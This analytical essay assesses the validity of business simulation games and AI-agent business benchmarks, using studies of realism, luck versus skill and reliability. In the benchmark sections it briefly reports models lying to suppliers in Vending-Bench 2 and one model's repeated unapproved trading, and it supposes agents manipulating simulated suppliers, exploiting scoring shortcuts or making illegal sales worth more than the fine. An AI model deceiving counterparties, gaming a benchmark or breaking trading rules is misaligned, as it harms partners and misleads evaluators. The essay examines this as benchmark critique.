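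House and colleagues concluded that the games mostly failed to reflect the relationships found in real business. That conclusion is fair for the Multinational Management Game. The Business Strategy Game matched those relationships about as often as coin tosses would, and eight of its nine matches depend on four weak correlations, none above 0.23.

It is harder to say that the formulas were at fault, because the correlations also depend on how the teams play. If a game rewards research spending only up to a point and most teams spend well beyond it, the biggest spenders will earn the least even in a realistic market. Among real companies, profits may instead drive research spending, since a profitable drug company can afford more research. Two years is also a short time for research to pay off in either setting.

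A game built around one known industry can match real business more closely. Wolfe and Jackson describe a 1987 study by Mehrez, Reichel and Olami, who used a game that recreated Israel's detergent industry and compared its Deterclean Company with the real Mecca Chemicals. The two companies' results were similar, particularly in the first year, but a comparison with one real company is limited evidence.

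Several researchers used a larger body of data, the Profit Impact of Marketing Strategies project (PIMS), which holds the performance histories of more than 3,800 companies. One of its main findings is that companies with a larger market share tend to be more profitable. Wellington found a significant positive correlation between market share and profitability in 440 simulated companies from two games. Almost any demand model would pass this test, because a company that makes better decisions than its rivals will gain both customers and profit. The correlation therefore does not show that the model reproduces the strength or causes of the real relationship.

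In 1995, Green and Faria proposed a more ambitious PIMS criterion, under which a game is valid if its winning strategies still win against new opponents. They started from a finding that the marketplace explains up to 80 percent of the variation in companies' performance. They took "marketplace" to mean the economic environment without the competitors, and inferred that a good strategy should keep working when the competitors change.

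Dickinson showed in *A Misuse of PIMS for the Validation of Marketing Management Simulation Games* (2003) that this reverses the finding. The 80 percent comes from a regression with 37 explanatory variables, and several of the most important, including price and product quality, measure a company relative to its competitors. Sidney Schoeffler, whose work Green and Faria cited, had expressly included competitors in the 80 percent. Dickinson also cites a review of 1,060 published estimates of how one product's price affects another's sales. About 85 percent of the estimates were positive, as expected if competitors matter. In his own game, winning companies nearly always earned less when he moved them among new rivals.

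Dickinson's objection to Green and Faria's test seems decisive. A game would pass most easily if its companies had no effect on one another, so the test gives designers a reason to leave competition out. Vending-Bench 2 would pass perfectly because each agent trades alone.

Dickinson's own proposal, to test a game's accounts against Benford's law, avoids this mistake but checks very little. The law predicts that in many kinds of financial figures the first digit will be *n* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*n*), so about 30 percent of figures start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. He tested 34,568 figures from the income statements of 48 students' companies in a game he had written, and the share starting with each digit differed from the prediction by an average of only 0.32 percentage points. But a game in which advertising drove customers away could produce figures that fit the law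 equally well.

Norris (1986), in *External Validity of Business Games*, explains why three decades of effort had produced so little. Business results depend on hundreds of variables, many of them hard to quantify. Most designers also wanted to achieve verisimilitude, the players' feeling that the situation is real, rather than reproduce a real industry. Some accepted that this might require making parts of a model unrealistic.

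### Fixed formulas and equal starts

A market can look realistic and still make a poor test if the best decision never changes. In the four-company market, with the same invented costs, if Company D's three rivals keep their prices at $8 for the whole game, Company D earns the most by charging about $6.80. It then earns $548 a round, compared with $500 at $8. A player who tries a few prices will soon find the best one and can charge it in every later round, so the final score mostly measures how quickly the player found it.

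If all three rivals match the $6.80 price, everyone's profit falls to $495, less than they earned before anyone cut prices. When rivals can respond, Company D has to predict what they will do, and no single price is best for the whole game.

Business gamers call working out the formula "cracking" the game. A designer can prevent this by making the formula obscure, but that does not make it realistic. Wolfe and Jackson mention a study of The Executive Game, a game whose demand function was almost impossible to crack but contained several constants with little or no economic meaning.

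AI benchmarks with fixed markets have the same weakness. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues calculate demand for an item by multiplying a base level for its category by six factors: price, weekend, promotion, season, current events and the shop's reputation. In some categories, the price factor peaks at a reference price that the agent can look up, and falls off equally on both sides. Below that peak, a higher price brings in more buyers as well as more money per sale, so an ordinary discount is always a mistake. An agent can get close to the best price in these categories by charging the reference price.

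Two further terms limit how much each product category and each shop can sell in a day, and they can outweigh all the other factors. On one promotion Saturday, they reduced the expected sales of an accessory from 128.2 units to 9. The limits stop an agent from growing its sales indefinitely by listing more of the same goods. Even a perfect agent would eventually stop growing, so the levelling-off that Fan and colleagues observed later in the year may partly reflect a full market rather than a decline in the agent's performance.

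A fixed market makes results repeatable, but it also lets a developer train a model on the published code until the model has learned this particular market. Its score would then rise, but it would be no better at running other businesses.

Business games usually start every company from the same position, because if one began with twice the cash, nobody could tell how much of its lead came from good play. Real managers usually take over companies with debts, old stock and unhappy customers, and have to compete with firms that are already ahead. The AI tests also give every model the same opening capital and a company with no history, so they are a better test of founding a business than of rescuing one.

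*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated cross-border wholesale shop from Alibaba, can save a run partway through and let different models continue from the same point. In one run, GPT-5.5 reached day 19 with no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. Starting every model from that point would test them all in the same realistically bad situation, so their results would be comparable.

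### Demand fitted to real data

In Vending-Bench, a language model generates products' prices and price elasticities, so an agent can sell almost anything, but the numbers are not tied to actual customers. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes 96 products from the sales records of Dominick's, a supermarket chain, and uses those records to set daily customer traffic, price sensitivity and suppliers' costs. The simulation first calculates how much customers buy in each category, then divides those sales among the products on the shelf according to how attractive each one is, much as a business game divides a market among companies.

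The records make the basic quantities plausible, but they provide little evidence about prices the chain never charged, which an agent is free to try. They also cover only part of the simulation. Zhang and colleagues took review texts from Amazon and news from financial articles, then wrote their own rules for how these affect sales. Returns and supplier changes are also based on rules or synthetic data.

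The return rates in RetailBench did not come from Dominick's, which affects how much one can conclude from its results. Zhang and colleagues found that agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 percent of the time and the best-quality one only 21.5 percent of the time. They regard this as superficial decision-making because poor goods lead to returns and bad reviews. That is reasonable inside the simulation, but how much a cheap supplier costs a shop depends on those return rates. Zhang and colleagues call RetailBench a stress test and not a full-fidelity simulator.

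Business Arena takes its products, supplier offers, minimum orders and delivery times from Alibaba.com listings, and bases its tariffs and demand cycles on outside sources. Unlike RetailBench, it has competitors that change their prices, stock and advertising while the agent works, so the best decision changes during the run. Several quite different strategies written by the team beat most of the models, which suggests that more than one way of playing can do well in this market.

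Pan and colleagues also tested for shortcuts, which few designers of business games did. For each of five parts of the simulation, they compared a sensible policy with one that neglected that part and one that misused it, keeping the rest of the strategy the same.

| Part of the simulation | Sensible policy | Better of the two bad policies | Gain from the sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of products | Use evidence of demand | Buy only the cheapest items | $63,600 |
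| Pricing | Cover all costs | Charge an extreme markup | $50,300 |
| Tariffs | Take them into account | Do not choose routes actively | $25,900 |
| Market events | Check the signals first | Follow every rumour | $6,600 |
| Customer service | Answer from evidence | Send generic replies | $5,600 |

The sensible policy won every time, which is good evidence that these ten shortcuts don't work. It is weaker evidence that no other shortcut would, because the team tested only the ones they had thought of. A model trained to maximise its score might find another.

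The simulated market is also too easy in some respects. An agent that followed every rumour did $17,300 better than one that ignored events, and checking the rumours added only another $6,600, so scepticism makes little difference to earnings. In the test of product choice, the public signals had a correlation of 0.972 with the true ranking of opportunities. Few real merchants have market research that good, though Pan and colleagues describe the evidence in their market as noisy.

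### Suppliers who can be talked round

Supplier negotiations involve a similar trade-off. When a language model plays the supplier, as in Vending-Bench, the agent can argue, mention other offers and ask about anything, as it could with a person. Fan and colleagues give two reasons for not using a language model as the supplier. The supplier's prices change from run to run because the model's output varies. A persuasive agent can also talk the supplier into selling below its minimum price, so the test partly measures skill at manipulating language models.

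In E-Commerce Bench, a fixed rule determines how suppliers negotiate, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. One supplier opens at ¥149.81 for an item with a reference price of ¥199.75. Its minimum price, which the agent never sees, is ¥101.27. After each offer, the rule determines whether the supplier accepts, walks away or names a new price, and the supplier concedes less to an agent that concedes quickly. If the language model's reply gets the price wrong, the software blocks the deal.

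This makes prices repeatable and closes off the most obvious exploit, lying to suppliers, which some models did in Vending-Bench 2. But honest persuasion has no effect either, whereas a good buyer might get a lower price from a real supplier by explaining that they plan to order every month. Because nothing the agent says affects the price, the benchmark also cannot show whether the agent would lie to get a better one.

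The wording of the replies still differs between runs. For some frauds the wording holds the main clue, so an agent may get a clearer warning in one run than in another. The designers also deliberately made one detail less realistic by giving the sales promotions invented names, because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set its prices from memory.

### What the markets leave out

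Zhang and colleagues note that RetailBench omits rival shops, staff, promotions and suppliers that have their own strategies. Staff are the hardest of these to model with a formula. A shop manager spends much of the day dealing with employees who fall ill, quarrel or do a job badly, while an agent in these simulations issues an instruction and the software carries it out. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent could manage employees.

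Credit is also scarce in E-Commerce Bench. An agent pays for its stock in full as soon as it makes a deal, whereas many real shops pay their suppliers weeks after delivery. One typical order brought in its first cash only on day 16. Some of the agents that went bankrupt with money on the way might have survived with ordinary trade credit, but others might have borrowed more and failed later with larger debts.

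Business Arena requires an agent to obtain approval before it sells in certain markets, and fines it for trading without approval. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines per run, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had none. But the fine, roughly $2,300 per violation, is the only penalty in the simulation, so an agent could raise its score by making an illegal sale that earned more than that. A real regulator could also close the shop or prosecute its owner.

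In E-Commerce Bench, a shop with the worst possible reputation attracts 15 percent of the demand it would have with the best, before the limits on daily sales apply, so poor service loses sales. Yet an agent can pay ¥500 to close a shop and reopen it later with its reputation reset. Real owners sometimes do this too, but their suppliers, landlords and banks may remember them.

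## Repeated-play experiments on skill and luck

Even in a realistic market, a score means little if the company that finishes first this month would finish fifth next month. Students who do badly in business games often blame luck. Researchers at the University of Windsor in Ontario ran most of the experiments that test this claim.

### Students against a random company

Dickinson and Faria reasoned that if students make sensible decisions, their companies should at least earn more than a company that decides at random. The random company's result is called a random-strategy baseline. The 660 students who played LAPTOP formed 165 companies, three to an industry. To each of the 55 industries, Dickinson and Faria added a fourth company and set all 32 of its decisions by random draw. After a practice round, everyone played eight rounds that counted. The table shows average earnings per share.

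| Round | Student companies | Random companies | Random as a share of student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.62 | −$0.52 | – |
| 2 | $0.57 | −$0.20 | – |
| 4 | $2.14 | $0.95 | 44% |
| 6 | $5.06 | $3.52 | 70% |
| 8 | $7.77 | $5.96 | 77% |
| All eight | $25.70 | $16.31 | 63% |

Over the whole game, the students earned 58 percent more than the random companies, but they often lost in individual rounds. Dickinson and Faria compared each student company with the random company in its industry in every round. The students won 61.8 percent of the 1,320 pairings, or 64.4 percent without the first two rounds. A company with no strategy therefore had a better than one in three chance of beating a given group of four students in any one round.

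Dickinson and Faria concluded that the students' decisions were systematic. The gap in total earnings supports this conclusion, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 90 tries. Their test of all eight rounds together is weaker evidence. They counted it as support, but its p-value was 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The students' choices also guided the random companies' decisions. LAPTOP accepts any price from $0 to $9,999, but nobody buys a computer above about $3,000, so a price drawn from the full range would usually have left a company with no sales. For each decision in each round, Dickinson and Faria therefore drew a number between the lowest and highest values that the three student companies in that industry had chosen. If the students' prices ran from $1,200 to $2,000, the random company's price fell in that range.

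The random company therefore benefited from the students' knowledge. With three student companies, the middle of the range is never more than a sixth of the range away from their average, so the random company played roughly the students' average strategy with noise added. When the students learned to stop overspending on advertising, the random company stopped too, which probably explains why its earnings rose from 44 percent of theirs in round 4 to 77 percent in round 8. But its decisions were not coordinated. It might pay its sales staff a high salary and a high commission in the same round, or double a budget and then halve it. The 58 percent is therefore closer to the value of consistent decisions than to the value of everything the students knew.

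Comparing student companies with random strategies also can't show whether the top-ranked student company was more skilled than the bottom-ranked one. If all 165 had been equally skilled and luck had decided their ranking, they could still have beaten the random companies by the same margin. Researchers need to have the same players play again to separate skill from luck among them.

### The same game twice

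Wellington and Faria (1995), in *Are Good Simulation Performers Consistently Good?*, had 555 students in 161 teams play the simulation game LAPTOP twice. The teams first played a practice round and six rounds that counted, in industries of six teams. The researchers then changed the game's settings and regrouped the teams for the second game, so that each new industry contained one team that had finished first, one that had finished second, and so on down to sixth.

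The correlation between a team's places in the two games was 0.44. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, a team that beat another in the first game would also beat it in the second about 65 percent of the time. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation probably lies between 0.31 and 0.56.

This figure may be too low because the researchers balanced the industries only for the second game. A good team could have finished third in the first game because it had drawn two better opponents. But the figure may also overstate skill, because all the teams played the same game again in the same course. A team that had worked out how customers responded to advertising could use that knowledge straight away. New settings and new rivals reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

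Results can also repeat for reasons other than ability. Wellington and Faria compared students whose teams finished in the top two both times with those whose teams finished in the bottom two both times. The successful students spent more time on their decisions, but their grade averages were no different. Perhaps they repeated their results through effort. An employer might value effort just as much as ability, but it is not what people usually mean by good business judgment.

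A team's ranking also doesn't show who earned it, since an idle member gets the same result as one who did the work. Thavikulwat and Pillutla (2004), in *The Tournament Concept in Assessment*, studied groups of 141 and 74 business students and found that scoring each student individually could solve this problem.

### A different game

If a game measures something like managerial competence, a student who does well in it should also do well in another game. Wellington, Faria and Whiteley (1997), in *Consistency in Simulation Performance Over Time and Across Simulation Games*, followed students from an introductory marketing course to a later course with a different teacher. The students played The Marketing Management Simulation in the first course and COMPETE, a more complex game, in the second. Of the 58 students who took both courses, 27 had played the first game alone rather than in a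 team. The correlation between their results in the two games was 0.058, practically zero.

With a sample of only 27, the data are compatible with any true correlation from about −0.33 to 0.43, and the top of that range is almost as high as the correlation in the same-game experiment. The second course also made students follow a prescribed sequence of marketing moves, which gave good players less room to stand out.

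Ten years later, Wellington, Faria and Hutchinson (2007), in *Consistency of Participant Simulation Performance Across Simulation Games of Growing Complexity*, repeated the study with 189 students, who played Merlin first and COMPETE in a later semester. The correlation between places was 0.135, with a probability of 0.064 that chance would produce it. When the researchers grouped the places into broader bands, it rose to 0.176 and became statistically significant. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, students from the top third of their Merlin industries averaged 2.58 in COMPETE, and students from the bottom third averaged 3.09. (The paper also gives the 1995 correlation as 0.4491. The original has 0.4419, so somebody swapped two digits.)

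| Year | First game | Second game | Players | Correlation | Chance that the better of two players does better again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | LAPTOP | LAPTOP, new settings | 161 teams | 0.44 | 65% |
| 1997 | Marketing Management Simulation | COMPETE | 27 students | 0.06 | 52% |
| 2007 | Merlin | COMPETE | 189 students | 0.135 | 54% |

The drop from 0.44 to 0.135 is too large to be sampling error, but the design of the 2007 study may explain part of it. In COMPETE, each student was one of a company's three regional managers. Some decisions applied to the whole company, so each student's result depended partly on the other two.

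Wellington and colleagues also suggest that weak students avoided the optional second course, and that this narrowed the range of ability and lowered the correlation. Their counts give little support to this. Of the 189 students, 79 had finished in the top third in Merlin, 58 in the middle and 52 in the bottom. Strong players were overrepresented, but this did not reduce the spread of scores, which is what would lower the correlation. With the thirds numbered 1 to 3, the variance is 0.673, compared with 0.667 for an even split.

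### Does this show that luck matters little?

Wellington and colleagues found a correlation of 0.058 in 1997 and allowed that luck might explain performance. In 2007, Wellington and colleagues found a correlation of 0.135 and concluded that "luck is not a major contributing factor to simulation game performance". The difference between the two correlations is well within sampling error, so they can't justify opposite conclusions.

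The 2007 conclusion relies on a statistically significant correlation, but significance doesn't show how large the correlation is. It means that the correlation is probably not zero, so luck does not decide everything, though it could still decide most things. In standard test theory, if two plays measure the same ability equally well, the correlation between them equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from that ability. A correlation of 0.135 therefore means that 86.5 percent of the variation has other causes.

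Gamlath (2009), in *Field testing two simulation games*, compared students' results across two rounds of each of two games, and between the games. Gamlath found significant consistency and likewise credited skill over luck. The same objection applies, because a statistically significant correlation can be small.

Some of the 86.5 percent may reflect differences in the skills that COMPETE and Merlin reward, rather than luck. A student could deserve first place in one and last place in the other, just as someone can be good at tennis and bad at chess. The same-game experiment suggests that this explains some of the variation, since results repeated much better when the game stayed the same.

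Combining the two correlations gives a rough breakdown. About 14 percent of the variation in finishing places reflects ability that carries over to another marketing game. Another 31 percent, the difference between 0.44 and 0.135, reflects an advantage that lasts only within one game. The remaining 56 percent does not repeat even within the same game, and includes the strength of the opponents a player happens to meet and lucky early guesses about hidden formulas. These percentages are only an illustration, because they come from different students playing different games, some in teams and some alone, but they give little support to the view that luck is a minor factor.

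### Moving the winning decisions

In Green and Faria's *Are Good Strategies Consistently Good?* (1995), about 430 students in 125 teams played twelve rounds of COMPETE, in 25 industries of five teams each. The researchers then moved each industry's winner into another industry whose own winner had been removed, and reran all twelve rounds using every team's original decisions.

Of the 25 transplanted winners, 18 won again and three came second. Green and Faria compared this with the five wins expected if each of the five companies had an equal chance, and concluded that a good strategy stays good against new competitors.

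The 20 percent baseline is too low, because the newcomer had already beaten four rivals and now faced four companies that had all lost. If every team had made its decisions at random and no company affected any other, the newcomer would lose only if the two highest earners among the ten companies in both industries came from its new industry. This is because the best company there has left, so only the second-best can beat the newcomer. The chance of that is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 percent. A winner that owed everything to luck would therefore win again 78 percent of the time, which is 19 or 20 times out of 25, compared with the 18 wins Green and Faria observed.

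A lucky guess about the demand formula stays lucky when a computer replays it in the same market, so the experiment does not show that the winners were skilled. The result suggests that the choice of opponents had little effect on who came first in COMPETE, which removes one possible source of luck in that game. It only partly supports the idea, which Green and Faria drew from the PIMS company data, that competitors can be ignored. One of the three winners that fell to fourth or fifth place had planned its shipments for the level of demand in its old industry. The other two had pulled out of one of the game's three markets, which hurt them much more against their new rivals. A team playing live could have noticed these problems and adjusted.

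### Choosing the best decision afterwards

A 2008 experiment tried to make the test interactive. Wellington, Faria and Hutchinson, in *Are Good Strategy Decisions Consistently Good?*, had 423 students play Merlin alone, in 73 industries. Each industry had one extra company, which the researchers called the "optimal" team. In every round they first ran the simulation with the students' decisions and looked up which student in the whole class had earned the most. They then gave that student's decision to the optimal team in every industry and ran the round again. (In the student's own industry, the optimal team got the second-best decision.)

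After eight rounds, the optimal teams had earned $3,723,670 on average, while the students had lost $638,422. The average final place was 1.47 for the optimal teams and 4.36 for the students. Wellington and colleagues took this as very strong evidence that good decisions stay good in other industries.

The margin is inflated because the researchers chose each decision after they knew how it had turned out, which no student could do. An investor who could wait until the end of each month and then buy the share that rose the most, at its old price, would beat everyone without any skill. The experiment is less extreme because the chosen decision had to earn its money again against different rivals, which removed any luck in its original opponents. But a guess that happened to suit that round's demand still helped in every industry. If 423 results differed only by chance and followed a bell curve,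 the best would still lie about three standard deviations above the average, and the researchers picked such a winner eight times.

The optimal team also took customers from the students it was compared with, just as Company D's price cut cost each of its rivals $60 in Goosen's market. The gap therefore partly reflects the harm this did to the students' results, as well as the quality of the optimal team's decisions.

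The round-by-round results are more informative than the total. In rounds 3 and 4, the decision that had just earned the most in the class finished, on average, between third and fourth place in its new industries. In those rounds, even a decision chosen with hindsight did not reliably work elsewhere. A fairer experiment would choose the decision in advance, for example by copying the student who had led the class up to the previous round.

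### How many plays would be enough?

If one result is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. Test designers have used the Spearman-Brown formula for more than a century to calculate the reliability of an average.

Suppose one play has a reliability of *r*. A share *r* of the variation in scores then comes from the players' ability, and the other 1 − *r* is error. Averaging *n* plays leaves the ability part unchanged, because each player brings the same ability every time. The errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to (1 − *r*)/*n*. The reliability of the average is therefore

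*r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), which simplifies to *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A common target for reliability is 0.8. With the same-game correlation of 0.44, five plays are enough, since (5 × 0.44) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.44) = 2.2 ÷ 2.76, or about 0.80. With the correlation of 0.135 between different games, it takes 26 games, since (26 × 0.135) ÷ (1 + 25 × 0.135) = 3.51 ÷ 4.375, or about 0.80.

Both answers are sensitive to the correlation used. Across the plausible range for the same-game correlation, the number of plays needed is about three to nine. For different games, the higher correlation of 0.176 would reduce the number to 19, and the top of the plausible range (0.27) would reduce it to 11. The bottom of that range is about zero, and at zero, no number of games would be enough.

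The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- Every play measures the same ability, and measures it equally well.
- Players' abilities do not change between plays.
- The errors in different plays are independent, so good luck in one doesn't make good luck in the next more likely.

Students break all of these assumptions to some extent. They learn from each game and may be bored by the fifth. A lucky discovery in the first play of a game keeps helping in later plays, so the formula counts it as ability. The figure of 26 games also assumes that every pair of games would correlate at 0.135, but the researchers had tested only one pair with a reasonable number of students. The figure is best read as meaning far more games than anyone will ever play.

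If the only ability that carries over from a marketing game to a job is the ability that also carries over between marketing games, the square-root limit on prediction caps the correlation between a single game's score and success in that job at 0.37.

### The same AI agent, run again

AI agents are easier to test repeatedly than students. A developer can start the same model from the same position as often as the budget allows, and the model carries nothing over from earlier runs unless someone gives it the records. Because learning and boredom don't change its performance between runs, its runs fit the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula much better than students' plays do.

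The early results varied enormously. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in the original Vending-Bench, starting with $500 each time.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that gained money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

Two of Sonnet's five runs gained nothing, so the other three must have averaged at least $3,370, and few of the five can have ended near the overall average. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and failed within days in the other four, without selling anything. Someone who ran each model once could easily have ranked Sonnet last. o3-mini made money more often than Sonnet did, which might matter more than the average to a shopkeeper who will run the agent only once.

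A small difference early in a run can decide the whole outcome. Many failures, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, began when the agent tried to stock goods on the morning they were due, before they had arrived, and got an error message. Agents lost nothing if they waited for the delivery, but those that treated the error as a crisis often never recovered. In o3-mini's worst run, the model made this mistake, looked for someone to fix the problem, and later began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out. It continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

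Newer models collapse less often than these old ones, but their results still vary between runs, as Qwen3.7-Max's five very different years in E-Commerce Bench show.

### EcoGym

Repeated runs show how dependable a model is in one simulation, but researchers have to test the same models in different simulations to find out whether their ranking carries over. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with three environments that share one interface. Vending is an open-source adaptation of Vending-Bench. In Freelance, the agent takes on paid tasks, such as coding and finance problems, while managing its energy and stress to avoid burnout. In Operation, the agent runs a content platform that loses users unless the agent acts, and it can take only one action a day, such as buying new users or tightening moderation.

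Each run lasted up to 365 simulated days. The team ran Vending five times per model and the other two environments three times. The table shows means and standard deviations, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Vending (net worth) | Freelance (income) | Operation (daily users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 ± 1,037 (1) | 2,697 ± 230 (1) | 1,396 ± 54 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 ± 634 (2) | 1,816 ± 569 (2) | 1,194 ± 55 (6) |
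| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,125 ± 411 (3) | 286 ± 494 (8) | 1,210 ± 219 (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 ± 329 (4) | 242 ± 374 (9) | 1,595 ± 71 (1) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,713 ± 290 (5) | 393 ± 403 (7) | 1,248 ± 43 (4) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,095 ± 244 (6) | 1,072 ± 188 (4) | 1,192 ± 199 (7) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1,069 ± 494 (7) | 1,029 ± 55 (5) | 1,081 ± 90 (9) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 ± 270 (8) | 1,434 ± 166 (3) | 1,096 ± 65 (8) |
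| GLM-5 | 933 ± 307 (9) | 1,022 ± 294 (6) | 1,272 ± 196 (3) |

No model led in all three environments, as Hu and colleagues emphasise, but Gemini 3 Pro came first in two and second in the other. The order below it changed far more. The rank correlation is 0.20 between Vending and Freelance, 0.40 between Vending and Operation, and −0.32 between Freelance and Operation. With only nine models, these figures are very uncertain. The correlation between Vending and Freelance rises to 0.79 if one compares amounts instead of ranks, because the two Gemini models lead both environments by wide margins.

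The clearest reversal involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. It led Operation by 199 users, nearly three times its own standard deviation, but in Freelance it earned less than a tenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Differences between runs cannot plausibly explain both results. In Operation, Sonnet produced a large amount of middling content while Gemini 3 Pro produced half as much of better quality, and the environment rewarded quantity. Gemini might have come first if the environment had penalized poor content more heavily.

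Hu and colleagues gave Freelance fewer runs than Vending because its results seemed to vary less in pilot tests. Their final figures do not support this for every model. Three of the nine models have a standard deviation larger than their mean in Freelance, while none does in Vending, so the order of the lower-ranked models in Freelance is little better than a guess.

They also had three people play Operation for about 45 minutes per run, after 15 minutes of practice. The people averaged 1,404 daily users, fewer than Sonnet and about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that models could outperform humans at some kinds of long-term planning, but the comparison covers only one environment, the one where Sonnet was strongest.

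### More runs or more simulations

Running a simulation more often reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs, so it can't make up for a narrow test. It is tempting to rely on repetition anyway, because rerunning a simulation is easy and building a new one takes months. A hundred more runs of Operation would make it more certain that Sonnet leads in Operation, but they wouldn't show how it performs in Freelance.

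In the rough breakdown of the student results, 56 percent of the variation changes with every play and 31 percent is specific to one game. Repeating one game averages out only the first part, while playing different games averages out both.

| Plays | Reliability as a measure of general ability |
|---|---|
| One game, once | 0.14 |
| One game, ten times | 0.27 |
| One game, without limit | 0.31 |
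| Five games, twice each | 0.54 |
| Ten games, once each | 0.61 |
| 26 games, once each | 0.80 |

Two plays each of five games test management far better than any number of plays of one game. Repeating one game does produce a very stable ranking, and ten plays would have a reliability of 0.89 as a measure of skill at that game. Someone who saw only that number might well conclude that the game is a good test of management, which the number doesn't show.

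The percentages for AI agents will be different, and nobody has yet run enough models through enough simulations to estimate them well. If a model's results vary little between runs, extra runs add almost nothing, which makes the case for more simulations even stronger. But if one run in five collapses, as happened in early 2025, researchers still need several runs of each simulation to find out how often it happens.

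The simulations also have to differ in what they require of the player. Hu and colleagues ran Vending with ranges of 8, 16 and 37 products. Gemini 3 Pro made more than Gemini 3 Flash with all three ranges, four times as much with the smallest and twice as much with the largest. Changing the number of products in the same shop is closer to repeating one simulation than to using three different ones.

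## Game scores compared with grades, exams and managers' play

Repeated play shows whether a player's score is stable, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to compare game scores with other evidence about the same players from about the same time, such as exam marks, course grades or colleagues' ratings. If the scores reflect managerial competence, they should agree at least moderately with other reasonable measures of it.

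### Do the highest earners learn the most?

Most teachers who use business games grade as though profit were a sign of learning. Washbush and Gosenpud (1994), in *Simulation Performance and Learning Revisited*, cite a survey in which 93 percent of 146 academic users graded students on competitive results. To test whether profit is a sign of learning, they wrote two equivalent versions of an exam on the problems that players face in Micromatic, a total enterprise simulation. Students at the University of Wisconsin–Whitewater took one version before playing and the other after thirteen simulated quarters. The researchers measured learning as the difference between the two marks.

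Two consecutive classes each gained between 14 and 15 percentage points on average. The table shows the gains by where a student's team finished.

| Class | Top finishers | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1992 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Autumn 1992 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 12.9 |

When the researchers split the spring class into just top and bottom finishers, the bottom group gained 17.7 points and the top group 11.5. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time, but this calculation treats 43 students as separate cases when they had played in only about 14 companies. The autumn class showed no significant difference. Its bottom group in the table probably contained just five students. (The paper prints 15, which would bring the class to 44 instead of 34.)

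Washbush and Gosenpud suggest that some teams find a good strategy early and coast, while teams that start badly learn from trying to catch up. Teams that fall too far behind may stop trying. In one autumn industry, a single company led from the third round, and the two companies that sank to the bottom had the industry's lowest learning scores. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Washbush and Gosenpud had found in 1993 that average performers who struggled learned more than high performers who struggled less, but another study found no correlation between struggling and learning.

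The main finding held up better. Washbush and Gosen (2001), in *An Exploration of Game-Derived Learning in Total Enterprise Simulations*, report on eleven studies over eight years (Gosen is the same person as Gosenpud). Players learned, but the highest earners did not learn the most. Some evidence suggested that students learned more when they thought their team was well organised.

The method may make any real relationship look weaker than it is. A student who scores 80 percent on the first exam can gain at most 20 points, so if the best players already knew more, they had less room to improve. Motivation may matter too. In the 1992 classes, students already knew how their company had done when they took the second exam, which counted for 10 percent of the course grade, so those with poor results had more reason to study for it.

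An assessor also needs to know how much a player understands now, whether or not the game taught it. Gosen and Washbush (2002) measured both learning and current understanding in *The Validity Investigation of a Test Assessing Total Enterprise Simulation Learning*, which followed 27 students who ran a company in teams for six quarters and then alone. Cumulative profit correlated at 0.12 with the gain between exams and at 0.02 with the final exam mark. So players who made more profit did not learn or know noticeably more, at least as measured by the exam.

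The exam may have been flawed. Gosen and Washbush compared students' exam gains with ten kinds of learning the students said they got from the game. The highest correlation, for financial analysis, was 0.33 and not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that they had, at best, very weak evidence that their exam was valid.

### Two positive results

A 2009 experiment seemed to reverse the pattern. In *Individual and Organizational Learning in a Top Management Game*, Wolfe and Deloach had 84 students run 14 companies in The Global Business Game for twelve quarters. After the second round and again at the end, the students filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how well their team noticed threats and opportunities, acquired knowledge and acted on it. The companies' final questionnaire scores correlated with earnings at 0.89 in one industry and 0.83 in the other.

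These correlations are too high to take at face value. The students rated their own teams after they knew the results, and people whose company did well are likely to remember it as alert and decisive. Improvement between the two questionnaires also correlated with earnings (0.65 and 0.93), but the same bias affects it. Comparing the early ratings with later profits would be a fairer test, though Wolfe and Deloach do not report that comparison. On individual scores, only 25 of the 84 students improved significantly in acquiring knowledge, five in noticing threats and opportunities, and one in making decisions.

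The other positive result is smaller and more believable. Gosenpud and Washbush (2010), in *The Relationship Between Learning and Performance in a Total Enterprise Simulation*, had students play Micromatic alone for sixteen quarters and write a paper explaining why they had done well or badly. One of the researchers, who did not know the class, rated 28 papers on a ten-point scale with the references to results whited out. The ratings correlated at 0.387 with performance in the game.

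Gosenpud and Washbush call this a pilot study and list its weaknesses, including its use of a single rater and the possibility that some hints of success remained after the whiting out. They still argue that a positive correlation dispels the idea that success in the game is luck, but the correlation they found leaves 85 percent of the variation in performance unexplained. With 28 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.66. The range for the 2002 result of 0.02 is similarly wide, from −0.36 to 0.40, so a true correlation of around 0.2 would fit both.

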